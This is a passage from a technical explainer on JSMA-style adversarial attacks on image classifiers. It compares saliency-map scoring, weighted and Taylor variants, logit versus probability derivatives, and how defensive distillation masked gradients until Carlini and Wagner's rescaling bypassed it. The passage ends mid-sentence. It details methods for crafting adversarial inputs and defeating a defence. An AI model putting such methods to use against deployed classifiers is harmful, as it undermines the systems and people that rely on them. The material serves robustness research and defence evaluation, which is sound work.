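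The 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues repeats the first comparison with the same figures for the non-targeted and maximal attacks but much higher ones for the targeted attacks. The targeted attack that raises pixels takes 34.8 changes on MNIST, 93.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 34.7 on CIFAR-10, and the one that lowers them takes 32.1, 82.2 and 36.9. These figures are 1.7 to 5.5 times the earlier ones, and they reverse the conclusion. The review reports that the non-targeted attack is much faster than the fastest targeted attack on all three datasets.

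The review describes the same protocol, which counts only the target reached in the fewest steps, so the protocol doesn't explain the difference. The new figures look more like averages over all the targets. The review notes that 34.8 changes is 4.4 per cent of an MNIST image, which agrees with the result of Papernot and colleagues, who averaged over all nine targets. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* also attacked every target and found averages of 44.6 changes on the MNIST test images and 46.1 on the CIFAR-10 test images, though with different networks and a limit on the number of changes. The lower figures from 2018 also fit a repeat in the same 2018 paper, in which retrained classifiers gave 17.9, 17.5 and 15.5.

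The 2018 figures are therefore the better guide to the easiest target. If the review's figures are averages over all targets, the two sets of results are compatible. The non-targeted attack would need slightly more changes than one aimed at the easiest class and far fewer than one aimed at a typical class.

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* later compared the non-targeted and maximal variants on 43 classes of German traffic signs, using a new implementation because the original code was unavailable. Each attack could change at most 3.7 per cent of the features in each of 1,000 test images. The non-targeted attack succeeded on 91.35 per cent of images with an average of 20.66 changed features, while the maximal attack succeeded on 98.44 per cent with an average of 18.99. The maximal attack took about twice as long, at 7,470 seconds compared with 3,604. It needs the derivatives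 of every class separately, whereas the non-targeted attack needs only those of the true class and of the sum of the others.

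## How does the map weigh raising the target class against lowering the others?

A feature that passes both sign conditions gets a score of alpha times the absolute value of beta. Papernot and colleagues could have added the two rates instead. They justify multiplying only by saying that the product takes all the derivatives into account and makes features easy to compare.

### What multiplying does

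The score is the product of alpha and the absolute value of beta, so for a given total it is largest when the two are equal. If they add up to 6, the score is 9 when both are 3, 5 when they are 5 and 1, and only 0.59 when they are 5.9 and 0.1. Halving either factor halves the score, so a feature with half the effect on the target needs twice the effect on the other classes to keep the same score.

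A factor near zero therefore brings the score close to zero unless the other factor is very large. A feature that has only one of the two effects scores zero, so a feature with an alpha of 10 and a beta of 0 ranks no higher than one that the map rejects. A high score always means that the feature has both effects, although one may be much stronger than the other. Papernot and colleagues write that high scores mark features that "will either increase the target class, or decrease other classes significantly, or both". This is true in that a score of 9 requires at least one factor to be 3 or more, but one effect alone is not enough for a high score.

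Adding the two effects instead of multiplying them gives a different ranking. Beta is negative for every feature with a positive score, so adding the sizes of the two effects gives alpha minus beta. The table compares the product with this difference for A, B and C, the three invented features that the increasing map accepted. The last column uses the average derivative of the other classes instead of the total, assuming ten classes.

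| Feature | Alpha | Beta | Product | Alpha minus beta | Alpha minus beta/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 6 | 5 | 2.33 |
| B | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.06 |
| C | 0.2 | −5 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.76 |

The product ranks A first, the difference ranks C first, and the difference from the average ranks B first. Dividing beta by 9 changes the order of the differences because it gives less weight to a fall in the other classes. It would divide every product by 9 and leave their order unchanged. Rescaling either factor doesn't change the product's ranking, so an attacker who uses it doesn't have to decide how to weigh a fall in the other classes against a rise in the target.

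That is convenient, but it doesn't make the ranking right. The last column gives the rate at which the target's logit gains on the average competitor, and B is well ahead of A on that measure even though A's product is three times as large. The average competitor also may not be the one that matters. Alpha and beta aren't enough to determine the right ranking, because beta doesn't show which of the other classes are falling.

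### How fast the target becomes more probable

The slope of the target's softmax probability, which showed that the map had misjudged features G and D, does depend on which classes fall. The formula for it is easiest to derive from the logarithm of that probability, which is

log F_t = Z_t − log(sum of exp(Z_j) over all classes j).

When feature x_i rises, the first term changes at the rate alpha. By the chain rule, the second changes at the rate (sum of exp(Z_j) × ∂Z_j/∂x_i) / (sum of exp(Z_j)). Since exp(Z_j) divided by the sum is F_j, this is the average of all the logit derivatives, with each class's probability as its weight. The average includes the target itself, with weight F_t. Subtracting it from alpha gives

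∂ log F_t / ∂x_i = (1 − F_t) × alpha − (sum over k ≠ t of F_k × ∂Z_k/∂x_i).

This rate is the slope of the target's probability divided by the probability itself, F_t. Dividing by F_t doesn't affect the ranking, because F_t is the same for every feature of a given image. A rate of 2 means that raising the feature by 0.01 makes the target about 2 per cent more probable, for example 0.102 instead of 0.100.

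The other probabilities add up to 1 − F_t, so the same rate can also take the form

sum over k ≠ t of F_k × (alpha − ∂Z_k/∂x_i).

Each bracket is the rate at which the target's logit gains on one competitor's, and it is weighted by that competitor's probability. In beta, every competitor has a weight of 1.

The difference can be large. Suppose the source class has a probability of 0.8 and the target 0.1, and that all of beta comes from the source class. The rates for A, B and C are then 4.2, 4.0 and 4.18, so the three features are almost equally good. If beta comes instead from a class with a probability of 0.05, and each feature's alpha and beta stay the same, the rates are 1.95, 3.63 and 0.43, so B is the best feature and C is nearly useless.

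In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Théo Combey, António Loison, Maxime Faucher and Hatem Hajri illustrate the problem using a classifier that gives the source class a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01, and every remaining class 0. With ten classes, seven of the nine terms in beta belong to classes that can't become less probable. The third class can lose only 0.01 and the source class can lose 0.5, yet the source class's term gets no more weight in beta than the others.

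The mismatch is worse when the classifier is confident. For three of their unaltered digits, Papernot and colleagues report a probability of 0.99 for the correct class and round every other probability to zero because it is below one in a million. At the start of an attack on such an image, the source class has nearly all the weight in the rate for log F_t, but beta gives it the same weight as each of the other eight non-target classes.

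### Two more features that the original map misjudges

Features H and J fail in the same way as G and D, and their numbers also show how much a full change to each would matter. Suppose a four-class classifier gives the source class a probability of 0.8, the target 0.1, and the other two 0.05 each. The logit derivatives are:

| | H | J |
|---|---|---|
| Source (probability 0.8) | 1 | −1 |
| Target (probability 0.1) | 0.1 | 2 |
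| Third class (probability 0.05) | −2 | 2 |
| Fourth class (probability 0.05) | −1 | 0.5 |
| Beta | −2 | 1.5 |
| Score in the original map | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sum of the other derivatives, weighted by probability | 0.65 | −0.675 |
| Rate of change of log F_t | −0.56 | 2.475 |

The map accepts H, like G, because two unlikely classes fall, and gives it a score of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. But raising H makes the target less probable. The weighted sum for the other classes is 0.8 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.65, so log F_t changes at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.65 = −0.56.

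The map rejects J, like D, because two unlikely classes rise by more than the source class falls. The weighted sum is −0.8 + 0.1 + 0.025 = −0.675, and the rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.675 = 2.475.

If the logits changed linearly, raising J by a full unit would increase the target class's probability from 0.10 to 0.50 and reduce the source class's from 0.80 to 0.20, so the classifier would predict the target, as the attacker wants. Raising H by the same amount would reduce the target's probability to 0.05 and increase the source class's to 0.94.

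H does little damage if better features are available, because its score is low. J's score of zero is a more serious problem, because the attack can't select J on its own while these derivatives hold.

### Weighting each class by its probability

Combey and colleagues repaired the map by replacing beta with the weighted sum in the formula for log F_t. Their Weighted JSMA, or WJSMA, scores a feature as

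- 0, if alpha < 0 or weighted beta > 0
- alpha × |weighted beta|, otherwise,

where weighted beta is the sum of F_k × ∂Z_k/∂x_i over the classes other than the target. This map rejects H, whose weighted beta is 0.65, and accepts J with a score of 2 × 0.675 = 1.35. The attack recalculates the probabilities after every step, so a class that starts with almost no weight gains weight if it becomes a serious competitor.

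If alpha is positive and the weighted beta is negative, a small increase in the feature always makes the target more probable, because both terms then add to the rate of change of log F_t.

A feature that fails the conditions can still raise the target's probability. With the same four probabilities, suppose a feature has logit derivatives of 1 for the source, 3 for the target and 0 for the other two classes. Its weighted beta is 0.8, so WJSMA rejects it, but log F_t rises at a rate of 0.9 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.9.

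Subtracting 2 from each of those derivatives gives a feature with derivatives of −1, 1, −2 and −2. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, so the two features have the same effect on every probability. WJSMA nevertheless gives the second a score of 1 × 1 = 1 and the first a score of zero. The original map has the same flaw, with scores of 5 and zero. Weighting corrects how much each competitor counts, but both maps still depend on whether each logit rises or falls, while the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

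WJSMA also keeps the product, which doesn't follow from the derivation. Combey and colleagues describe a large alpha and a very negative weighted beta as "one way" to obtain a large rate, but the rate is a sum. Suppose one feature has an alpha of 1 and a weighted beta of −1, and another has an alpha of 4 and a weighted beta of −0.1. WJSMA scores them 1 and 0.4 and so picks the first, although their rates are 1.9 and 3.7.

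An attacker could rank features by the rate itself, which is the negative gradient of the standard loss for a targeted attack and takes one backward pass to compute. Combey and colleagues did not test that ranking, so their results show what the weights add to the product but not whether the product works better than the rate alone.

### Adding the room that a feature has left

A feature with a large derivative is of little use if it is already close to its maximum, because it can hardly increase but still counts as one changed feature. Combey and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, Taylor JSMA (TJSMA), which multiplies both alpha and weighted beta by how far the feature can still move. This distance is the maximum value minus the current value for a feature that the attack raises, and the current value minus the minimum for one that it lowers.

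The name refers to the first-order Taylor expansion. Alpha times the feature's distance from its maximum predicts how much the target logit will rise if the feature is raised to that maximum. Weighted beta times the same distance gives the corresponding prediction for the other classes.

Both factors in a single feature's score include the room, so the room is squared. If J had a current value of 0, its score would stay at 1.35, but at 0.5 it would fall to a quarter of that, 0.34. Squaring the room gives the same score to features with the same predicted changes, such as a feature with half the room and twice the derivatives of another. If the WJSMA score were multiplied by the room only once, the feature with less room would score twice as high as the other.

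### How much the weights helped

Combey and colleagues compared the three attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For every correctly classified image, they tried all nine wrong classes as targets. Each step raised two features to their maximum, and an attack failed if it hadn't reached its target after 56 steps, when it had changed 112 features. That limit was 14.5 per cent of the features in an MNIST image and 3.7 per cent of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The averages in the table cover only successful attacks.

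| Images | Measure | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training | Success (%) | 87.68 | 97.14 | 98.66 |
| | Features changed | 44.34 | 37.86 | 35.22 |
| MNIST, test | Success (%) | 87.34 | 96.98 | 98.68 |
| | Features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, training | Success (%) | 86.17 | 95.91 | 97.40 |
| | Features changed | 47.00 | 38.54 | 36.86 |
| CIFAR-10, test | Success (%) | 84.91 | 94.99 | 96.96 |
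| | Features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

Most of the improvement comes from the weights. On the MNIST test images, they account for 9.6 of the 11.3 percentage points gained in success rate and 6.5 of the 9.1 features saved. The weights cut the failure rate from 12.7 per cent to 3.0 per cent, and adding the room factor cut it to 1.3 per cent.

The averages probably understate the difference because they leave out JSMA's failures, and the other two attacks succeeded in many of those cases. Counting every failure as 112 changed features would raise the MNIST test averages to 53.2 for JSMA, 40.3 for WJSMA and 36.5 for TJSMA.

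How much the new versions improve the success rate depends on the network. On a less accurate MNIST network, JSMA already succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time, and both new versions exceeded 99.5 per cent. The weights also don't help on every image. On the MNIST images where JSMA needed fewer changes than one of the new versions, it saved fewer than 10 features on average, compared with over 17 extra features on the images where it needed more.

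The weights add only a few multiplications to each step, so fewer steps also mean less time. Attacking the first 1,000 MNIST test images one by one took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with WJSMA and 2,797 with TJSMA. When Combey and colleagues processed the images as one batch, all three attacks took about 250 seconds each, because a batch doesn't finish until its slowest image does.

They also tested whether a network could learn to resist the attacks. They trained three new MNIST networks, each with 20,000 extra images that one of the attacks had altered. The table gives success rates against each network, in per cent.

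| Extra training images from | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 77.94 | 84.79 | 85.08 |
| WJSMA | 77.61 | 90.05 | 92.01 |
| TJSMA | 76.42 | 86.18 | 87.36 |

All three attacks became less successful, but their order stayed the same. The network trained on plain JSMA's images resisted both WJSMA and TJSMA best, even though those two are the stronger attacks. WJSMA and TJSMA also largely lost their advantage of changing fewer features. Against the network trained on TJSMA's images, the three attacks changed 54.26, 54.20 and 54.49 features on average, although WJSMA and TJSMA succeeded on more images.

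Combey and colleagues found that weighting the other classes by their probabilities also improved the non-targeted attack. On the 1,000 traffic-sign images, the success rate rose from 91.35 to 95.31 per cent and the average number of changed features fell from 20.66 to 17.63. With the room factor, the success rate was 96.87 per cent and the average was 15.86 features. Weighting also improved the maximal attack, raising its success rate from 98.44 to 99.37 per cent and reducing the average from 18.99 to 15.52 features. The researchers did not test the maximal attack with the room factor, because that would need different formulas for raising and lowering a feature.

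The weights probably explain only part of the non-targeted attack's speed-up. With them, the time fell by 79 per cent, from 3,604 seconds to 760, but the attack took only about 23 per cent fewer steps, assuming every failed attack used all 56. The rest of the speed-up probably comes from differences between the implementations.

Gao and colleagues independently found that the weights help. In their untargeted test, each attack could change 8 pixels of a CIFAR image. WJSMA succeeded on 51.56 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images and the non-targeted JSMA on 43.79 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 49.78 and 43.87 per cent. They used a different network, ResNet18, and a much tighter limit on the number of changes, so the benefit isn't specific to Combey and colleagues' set-up.

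### Counting only the strongest competitor

Even the rate for log F_t doesn't measure exactly what an attacker needs, because the target can become more probable without getting any closer to being the predicted class. Suppose the source class has a probability of 0.4, the target 0.1, and two other classes 0.25 each. A feature with logit derivatives of 1, 0.5, −2 and −2, respectively, raises log F_t at a rate of 1.05, and WJSMA accepts it. If the logits changed linearly, increasing this feature by a full unit would raise the target from 0.10 to 0.12 and the source class from 0.40 to 0.82.

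The loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced for their own attack avoids this problem by comparing the target's logit with the largest of the others. This amounts to a third choice of weights, 1 for the strongest competitor and 0 for the rest. In the example, the source logit rises 0.5 faster than the target's, so the feature is harmful under this loss.

*JMA A General Algorithm to Craft Nearly Optimal Targeted Adversarial Examples* argues that considering only two logits at a time is suboptimal in general. Changing a feature might lower the strongest competitor but raise the second strongest past the target. The paper accepts that raising the target's probability is the best strategy when an image has exactly one label, but objects to it for other kinds of classifier, such as those that give an image several labels at once.

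Some evidence also counts against relying on log-probabilities. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that projected gradient descent often overestimates networks' robustness when it uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of a class's probability. The gradients of that loss guide the search poorly, which led researchers to develop alternatives such as Carlini and Wagner's loss.

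One possible cause affects untargeted attacks more than targeted ones. If the source class has a probability close to 1, the derivative of its log-probability is close to zero, because every other class has a tiny weight. The derivative of the target's log-probability doesn't shrink, because the source class has a weight close to 1.

For a confident classifier, weighting the non-target classes by probability gives nearly the same result as counting only the strongest one, because the source class has most of the weight. In the example of H and J, the source class has 89 per cent of the non-target weight. For the digits that the network of Papernot and colleagues classified with probability 0.99, it has almost all the weight. The two methods differ most when several classes have similar probabilities, which can happen later in an attack, after the source class has lost much of its lead.

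### Other ways to combine the two effects

Later attacks differ in how they combine the two effects. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) builds on JSMA and its maximal variant but scores each pixel only by the magnitude of its gradient. It then selects whole blocks of pixels rather than single ones. The magnitude doesn't show whether to raise or lower a pixel, but the attack doesn't need that information to choose blocks because it later alters them using gradient steps.

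Gao and colleagues add their suppression and promotion gradients instead of multiplying them. Because a sum depends on the scale of its parts, they had to choose how to scale each gradient. They divided each one by its average magnitude, then scaled up the suppression gradient. On CIFAR-10, this makes the suppression gradient ten times as large as the promotion gradient on average. They justify this factor by experiment rather than by derivation.

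They also tested each gradient alone. On CIFAR-10, the suppression gradient succeeded on 35.75 per cent of the images, the promotion gradient on 30.66 per cent, and the two together on 43.98 per cent. This supports using both effects, but the test doesn't fully separate them, because the promotion gradient also lowers the current class and the suppression gradient can raise one chosen alternative. They didn't test multiplying the two gradients, so the results don't show whether adding them is better.

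*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* relies less on the formula. It uses the gradient only to suggest pixels, then measures the loss to decide whether to accept a change.

The original unweighted product is still in use. *ARMOR* (2026), which combines JSMA with other attacks, selects the pair of pixels with the largest −alpha × beta. Its classifier has only two classes, real and fake, so weighting by probability would not change which pair it selects. The other class's probability would multiply every feature's beta by the same positive number, leaving the signs and ranking unchanged.

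The choice between a product and a sum still matters with two classes. The rate for log F_t is then the other class's probability times the difference alpha minus beta, so ranking features by the rate or by the difference gives the same order. If A, B and C were features of a two-class image, the product would choose A, but C would raise the target's probability slightly faster.

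## Should the derivatives be taken before or after the softmax?

Alpha and beta depend on which outputs the attacker differentiates. Papernot and colleagues wrote the formula for the map with the class probabilities, which come after the softmax. In their experiments, they instead differentiated the logits, which are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. That layer has one neuron for each of the ten digits.

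They chose the logits because the softmax forces its outputs to sum to 1, which leads to "extreme derivative values" and makes the map less accurate. They report better results with the logits but print no comparison. They also use this choice to justify having two sign conditions, since logits have no fixed sum.

Later papers disagree about which version came first. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* treats the logit version, which it names JSMA-Z, as the original, and describes the probability version, JSMA-F, as a modification that Papernot's team made for a later paper. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* defines the original with probabilities and credits the logit version to Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who wrote *Towards Evaluating*. The first account matches the 2015 experiments and the second matches the printed formula, so results published for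 "JSMA" may come from either version.

### Outputs that sum to one

For every input, the probabilities of all K classes satisfy

F_1 + F_2 + … + F_K = 1.

The right-hand side is constant, so its derivative with respect to any feature is zero. The derivative of the left-hand side is the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities, which is alpha + beta, so beta = −alpha.

Every gain in the target's probability is then an equal loss for the other classes combined, so beta is negative exactly when alpha is positive. The two sign conditions become one, the score becomes alpha squared, and there is no longer a trade-off between raising the target and lowering the others.

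The three-pixel classifier from earlier, with "seven" as the target, shows how much the choice of output can matter:

| Feature | Alpha and beta from logits | Result | Alpha and beta from probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1, 3 | Rejected by both maps | −0.30, 0.30 | Lower it (score 0.09) |
| x2 | 2, −1 | Raise it (score 2) | 0.67, −0.67 | Raise it (score 0.45) |
| x3 | 0, 0 | Score 0 | 0.28, −0.28 | Raise it (score 0.08) |

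Both versions rank x2 first. With probabilities, the decreasing map also accepts x1, and removing just over half the ink there turns the "one" into a "seven". The increasing map accepts x3, which is less useful because full ink there makes all three logits equal to 1, so "seven" becomes more probable but only ties with the other two classes.

Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the probability version of the increasing map ranks features by how fast they raise the target's probability. Ranking them by how fast they raise log F_t, or by the gradient of the standard targeted loss, gives the same order. Experiments with the probability version therefore also test ranking by the loss gradient, although the papers don't describe them that way.

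The identity also simplifies the search over pairs of features. A pair's beta is also the negative of its alpha, so its score is the square of the sum of the two features' alphas. The best pair to raise is always the two features with the largest alphas, so an attacker can find it without comparing pairs.

The extreme derivatives that worried Papernot and colleagues don't affect this ranking in exact arithmetic. The slope of the target's probability has F_t as a factor for every feature, so if F_t is one in a million, all the slopes shrink by the same factor. The ranking can fail only when the slopes become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

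### The same classifier with different logits

Logits avoid that rounding but have a different weakness. The argument here is a derivation from the softmax formula, not a published finding about the attack. Suppose someone adds the same function of the input, s(x), to every logit. Each exponential gains the factor exp(s(x)), and so does their sum, so the factor cancels:

exp(Z_k + s) / (sum of exp(Z_j + s)) = exp(Z_k) / (sum of exp(Z_j)).

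Every probability stays the same for every input, so the altered classifier behaves exactly like the original. Its alphas and betas are different, though. If s has slope c with respect to a feature, alpha becomes alpha + c. Beta is a sum over the other K − 1 classes, so it becomes beta + (K − 1)·c. With ten classes, the invented feature D, whose alpha is 3 and beta is 1, changes as follows:

| Slope of the added function | Alpha | Beta | Score in the increasing map | Alpha minus beta/9 |
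|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 (rejected) | 2.89 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | 8.75 | 2.89 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | −12.5 | 18.75 | 2.89 |
| −3 | 0 | −26 | 0 | 2.89 |

Raising D has the same effect on the predictions in all four rows, yet the map rejects it in the first row and might rank it first in the third. The last column, which shows how fast the target's logit increases relative to the average competing logit, is also the same in every row. The map can accept or reject any feature with a positive value in that column, depending on the slope c.

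Only one combination of alpha and beta, the one in the last column, is relevant to predictions. The remaining information is their sum, which is the slope of the total of all the logits. This sum is irrelevant because changing every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yet when two features have the same gain on the average competitor, the logit map's ranking of them depends entirely on the sum. The apparent balance between raising the target and lowering the others therefore partly reflects how the network happens to set the common level of its logits.

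An attacker could remove the common part by subtracting the average logit from each logit before differentiating. The adjusted logits always sum to zero, so beta again equals minus alpha, and D's values become 2.6 and −2.6 in every row. This correction would still count all competitors equally, whereas the softmax and the weighted maps weight each competitor by its probability.

Ordinary classification training doesn't fix the common level of the logits, because its loss depends only on the probabilities. The comparisons of the two versions don't measure how much that level varies with the input in trained networks. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because they give an image typical of one class, but that doesn't matter to an attacker.

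### Which version changes fewer features

Wiyatno and Xu compared the two versions in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*. Their networks were trained with the distillation procedure described below at its neutral setting, which left them close to ordinary networks. The table gives the average number of changes, first for probabilities and then for logits.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
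|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, raising pixels | 17.9 / 52.0 | 17.5 / 45.1 | 15.5 / 42.2 |
| Targeted, lowering pixels | 16.9 / 44.5 | 32.3 / 88.5 | 19.3 / 54.3 |
| Non-targeted, raising pixels | 18.8 / 20.0 | 18.9 / 19.6 | 18.6 / 22.6 |
| Non-targeted, lowering pixels | 17.8 / 19.0 | 34.2 / 39.1 | 23.5 / 28.6 |
| Maximal | 14.1 / 15.3 | 18.8 / 22.0 | 19.1 / 25.7 |

Attacks that used derivatives of the probabilities needed fewer changes in every case, the opposite of what Papernot and colleagues reported. Success rates don't explain the gap, since nearly all the attacks succeeded. The lowest rate was 95.4 per cent, for the targeted logit attack that lowered pixel values on Fashion-MNIST.

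The size of the gap is odd, however. Using logits took 2.6 to 2.9 times as many changes as using softmax outputs in the targeted attacks, but at most about 1.2 times as many in the non-targeted ones. Wiyatno and Xu say they counted only the easiest target for each image, yet when both attacks used logits and raised pixels on MNIST, the targeted attack took more than twice as many changes as the non-targeted one.

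*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports separate figures for easy, random and hard targets, which may help explain this. On MNIST it used the same network design as Wiyatno and Xu. It attacked the first 1,000 test images from each dataset and, like them, counted an attack as successful regardless of how many features it changed.

| Target | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits |
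|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 17 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Random | 45 | 56 | 110 | 58 |
| Hardest | 100 | 180 | 240 | 150 |

Wiyatno and Xu report 17.9 changes with probabilities, close to the 17 for the easiest target. With logits they report 52.0, which is close to the 56 for a random target and far from the 20 for the easiest. They may therefore have averaged their targeted logit figures over all the targets and compared them with probability figures for the easiest target only. This is a guess from the numbers, but it would also explain why the non-targeted attacks show almost no gap between logits and probabilities.

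On MNIST, using probabilities probably reduces the number of changes by about 15 to 20 per cent rather than two thirds. That is still evidence against what Papernot and colleagues expected, although they used a different network on the same digits. On CIFAR-10 the two papers contradict each other. Carlini and Wagner found that logits needed little more than half as many changes as probabilities for a random target, while Wiyatno and Xu found probabilities better in all five comparisons. Neither version reliably needs fewer changes on ordinary networks.

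### Training a network on another network's probabilities

The choice matters far more against a defence from the same period. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. Their version, defensive distillation, uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with an extra number T, the temperature:

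F_k = exp(Z_k / T) / (sum of exp(Z_j / T)).

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, then uses its probabilities as new labels for the training images. An ambiguous seven might get the label "0.6 seven, 0.4 one" instead of "seven". The defender trains a second network on these labels at the same temperature, then resets the temperature to 1 before using it.

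The authors expected the softer labels to keep the second network from overfitting its training images, so that its outputs would change more gradually around them. They tested this with JSMA on 100 images from each collection, trying all nine wrong classes for each image and changing at most 112 features per attempt. The table gives the percentage of the 900 attempts on each collection that succeeded.

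| Temperature in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

The defence lowered accuracy by at most 1.37 percentage points on either collection. It also made the derivatives that the attack uses far smaller. Their mean size was below 10^−40 for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at a temperature of 100.

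Papernot and colleagues took the small derivatives as a sign that the network had become smoother. They also estimated that the share of features an attacker must change on MNIST rose from 1.55 to 14.08 per cent. But the attack stopped at 112 features, or 14.3 per cent. If they counted failed attacks at that limit, the second figure mostly reflects the attack's failure, not the number of changes a better attack would need.

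### Why the derivatives vanish

A softmax temperature T adds a factor of 1/T to the earlier formula for the slope of the target's probability. Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the network less sensitive. They supposed that the lower sensitivity would remain in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

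Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave a different explanation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Training favors confident answers, and the network can compensate for division by T by making its logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. When the temperature returns to 1, these large logits enter the softmax undivided.

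If we multiply the logits of the three-pixel classifier by 100, they become 200 for "one", 100 for "seven" and 0 for "four". The prediction is still "one", but the probability of "seven" drops from 0.24 to about 4 × 10^−44. The slope of that probability with respect to x2, the best pixel to raise, is about 10^−41, and the map squares it to get a score of roughly 10^−82. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format that such programs usually use is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the score as zero. Every other pixel also gets zero, so the attack can't use the scores to choose a pixel.

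The classifier is no harder to fool than before. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so raising x2 by a little over 0.25 still changes the prediction to "seven". Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides the derivatives that an attack follows but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

### Does the logit version fail too?

The logit map doesn't pass through the softmax, so this rounding shouldn't affect it. But Carlini and Wagner wrote that it fails "spectacularly" on distilled networks for another reason. It may exclude a useful pixel because changing it would also raise the logit of a very unlikely class, as happened with feature D. They argued that larger logits make this problem worse.

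Enlarging every logit by the same factor wouldn't make the logit version do worse. If every logit is 100 times larger, every alpha and beta is 100 times larger with the same sign, and every score is 10,000 times larger, so the map accepts the same features and ranks them in the same order. Distilled networks aren't exact enlargements of ordinary ones, so the logit version could still do worse on them for some other reason.

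Carlini and Wagner's papers do not establish the failure by measurement either. The 2016 paper quotes the 0.45 per cent success rate from the original defence and notes in a footnote that Papernot's team had used probabilities for that test, but it gives no rate for the logit version. *Towards Evaluating* states that all earlier attacks fail on distilled networks, but its table of results for those networks lists only the three attacks it introduces.

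Wiyatno and Xu did measure it, on networks distilled at a temperature of 100. These are the results for the targeted attack that raises pixels:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with probabilities (%) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Success with logits (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Features changed with logits | 37.1 | 32.5 | 46.8 |

When the attack used derivatives of the probabilities, its few successes took about three changes on average, so they probably came from images that the network was already close to misclassifying. When it used derivatives of the logits, it needed fewer changes on the distilled MNIST network than on the ordinary one, where it needed 52.0.

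Wiyatno and Xu noted that this contradicts Carlini and Wagner. Wiyatno and Xu's test was lenient, since it set no limit on the number of changes and counted an image as a success if any one target worked. But the average of 37 changes is well below the original test's limit of 112, so the missing limit probably does not explain most of the successes. The simplest explanation is that the defence stopped the attack only because its designers differentiated the probabilities, although they had chosen the logits for their own earlier experiments.

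### Repairing the attack

In 2015 Papernot and colleagues wrote that an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to exploit that knowledge. Carlini and Wagner found a way within a year. They kept the probabilities but divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which brought the derivatives back to a normal size. They also replaced the product of alpha and beta with the difference alpha minus beta, and picked one pixel at a time instead of two.

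This attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of the images against an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86 per cent against an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels on average, so distillation offered no protection. Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they designed their changes to the attack for distilled networks.

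In exact arithmetic, only the division by T should matter. Since beta equals minus alpha, the difference alpha minus beta is twice alpha, which gives the same ranking as alpha squared. The paper's printed formula actually subtracts the sum of the derivatives of all ten probabilities, which is always zero. The paper reports slightly better results with the difference than with the product. Rounding could be responsible, because in 32-bit arithmetic the square of a small number can round to zero when the number itself doesn't. The paper also reports that single pixels worked as well as pairs, which fits beta being minus alpha, since the best pair is then the two best pixels.

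Wiyatno and Xu left this repair out of their comparison because they didn't want to assume that the attacker knows which defence the network uses. That restriction is fair if the attacker sees only the outputs, but JSMA requires the weights, and an attacker who has those can see that the logits are unusually large and rescale them without knowing T.

*Towards Evaluating* then introduced three attacks that need no modification for distilled networks, because they compare logits directly. All three succeeded on every image. The attack that minimises the number of changed features changed an average of 19 for a random target on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, compared with 16 and 13 on ordinary networks. The paper also showed that adversarial examples built on an ordinary network could fool distilled networks. Building these examples doesn't require the distilled network's derivatives, so masking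 those derivatives can't prevent the attack.

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) concedes that attackers could by then evade the original defence. It links this weakness to gradient masking and proposes a revised version.

Defensive distillation is now mainly a historical example of how a weak test can make a defence look strong. Carlini and Wagner asked designers to work out why an attack fails and to try attacks aimed at their particular defence. Researchers now generally expect such tests, called adaptive attacks, before they believe a claim of robustness. They also treat very small derivatives as a warning that the attack may have failed for numerical reasons.

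## Why does the search change two features at a time, and when does it stop?

An adversarial saliency map ranks features for one change to one image. JSMA applies the map repeatedly until the classifier predicts the target. In the version that Papernot and colleagues ran on MNIST, the attacker chooses the target class, the size of each change, called theta, and the largest share of pixels that may change. Every pixel starts as a candidate, and the search then repeats these steps:

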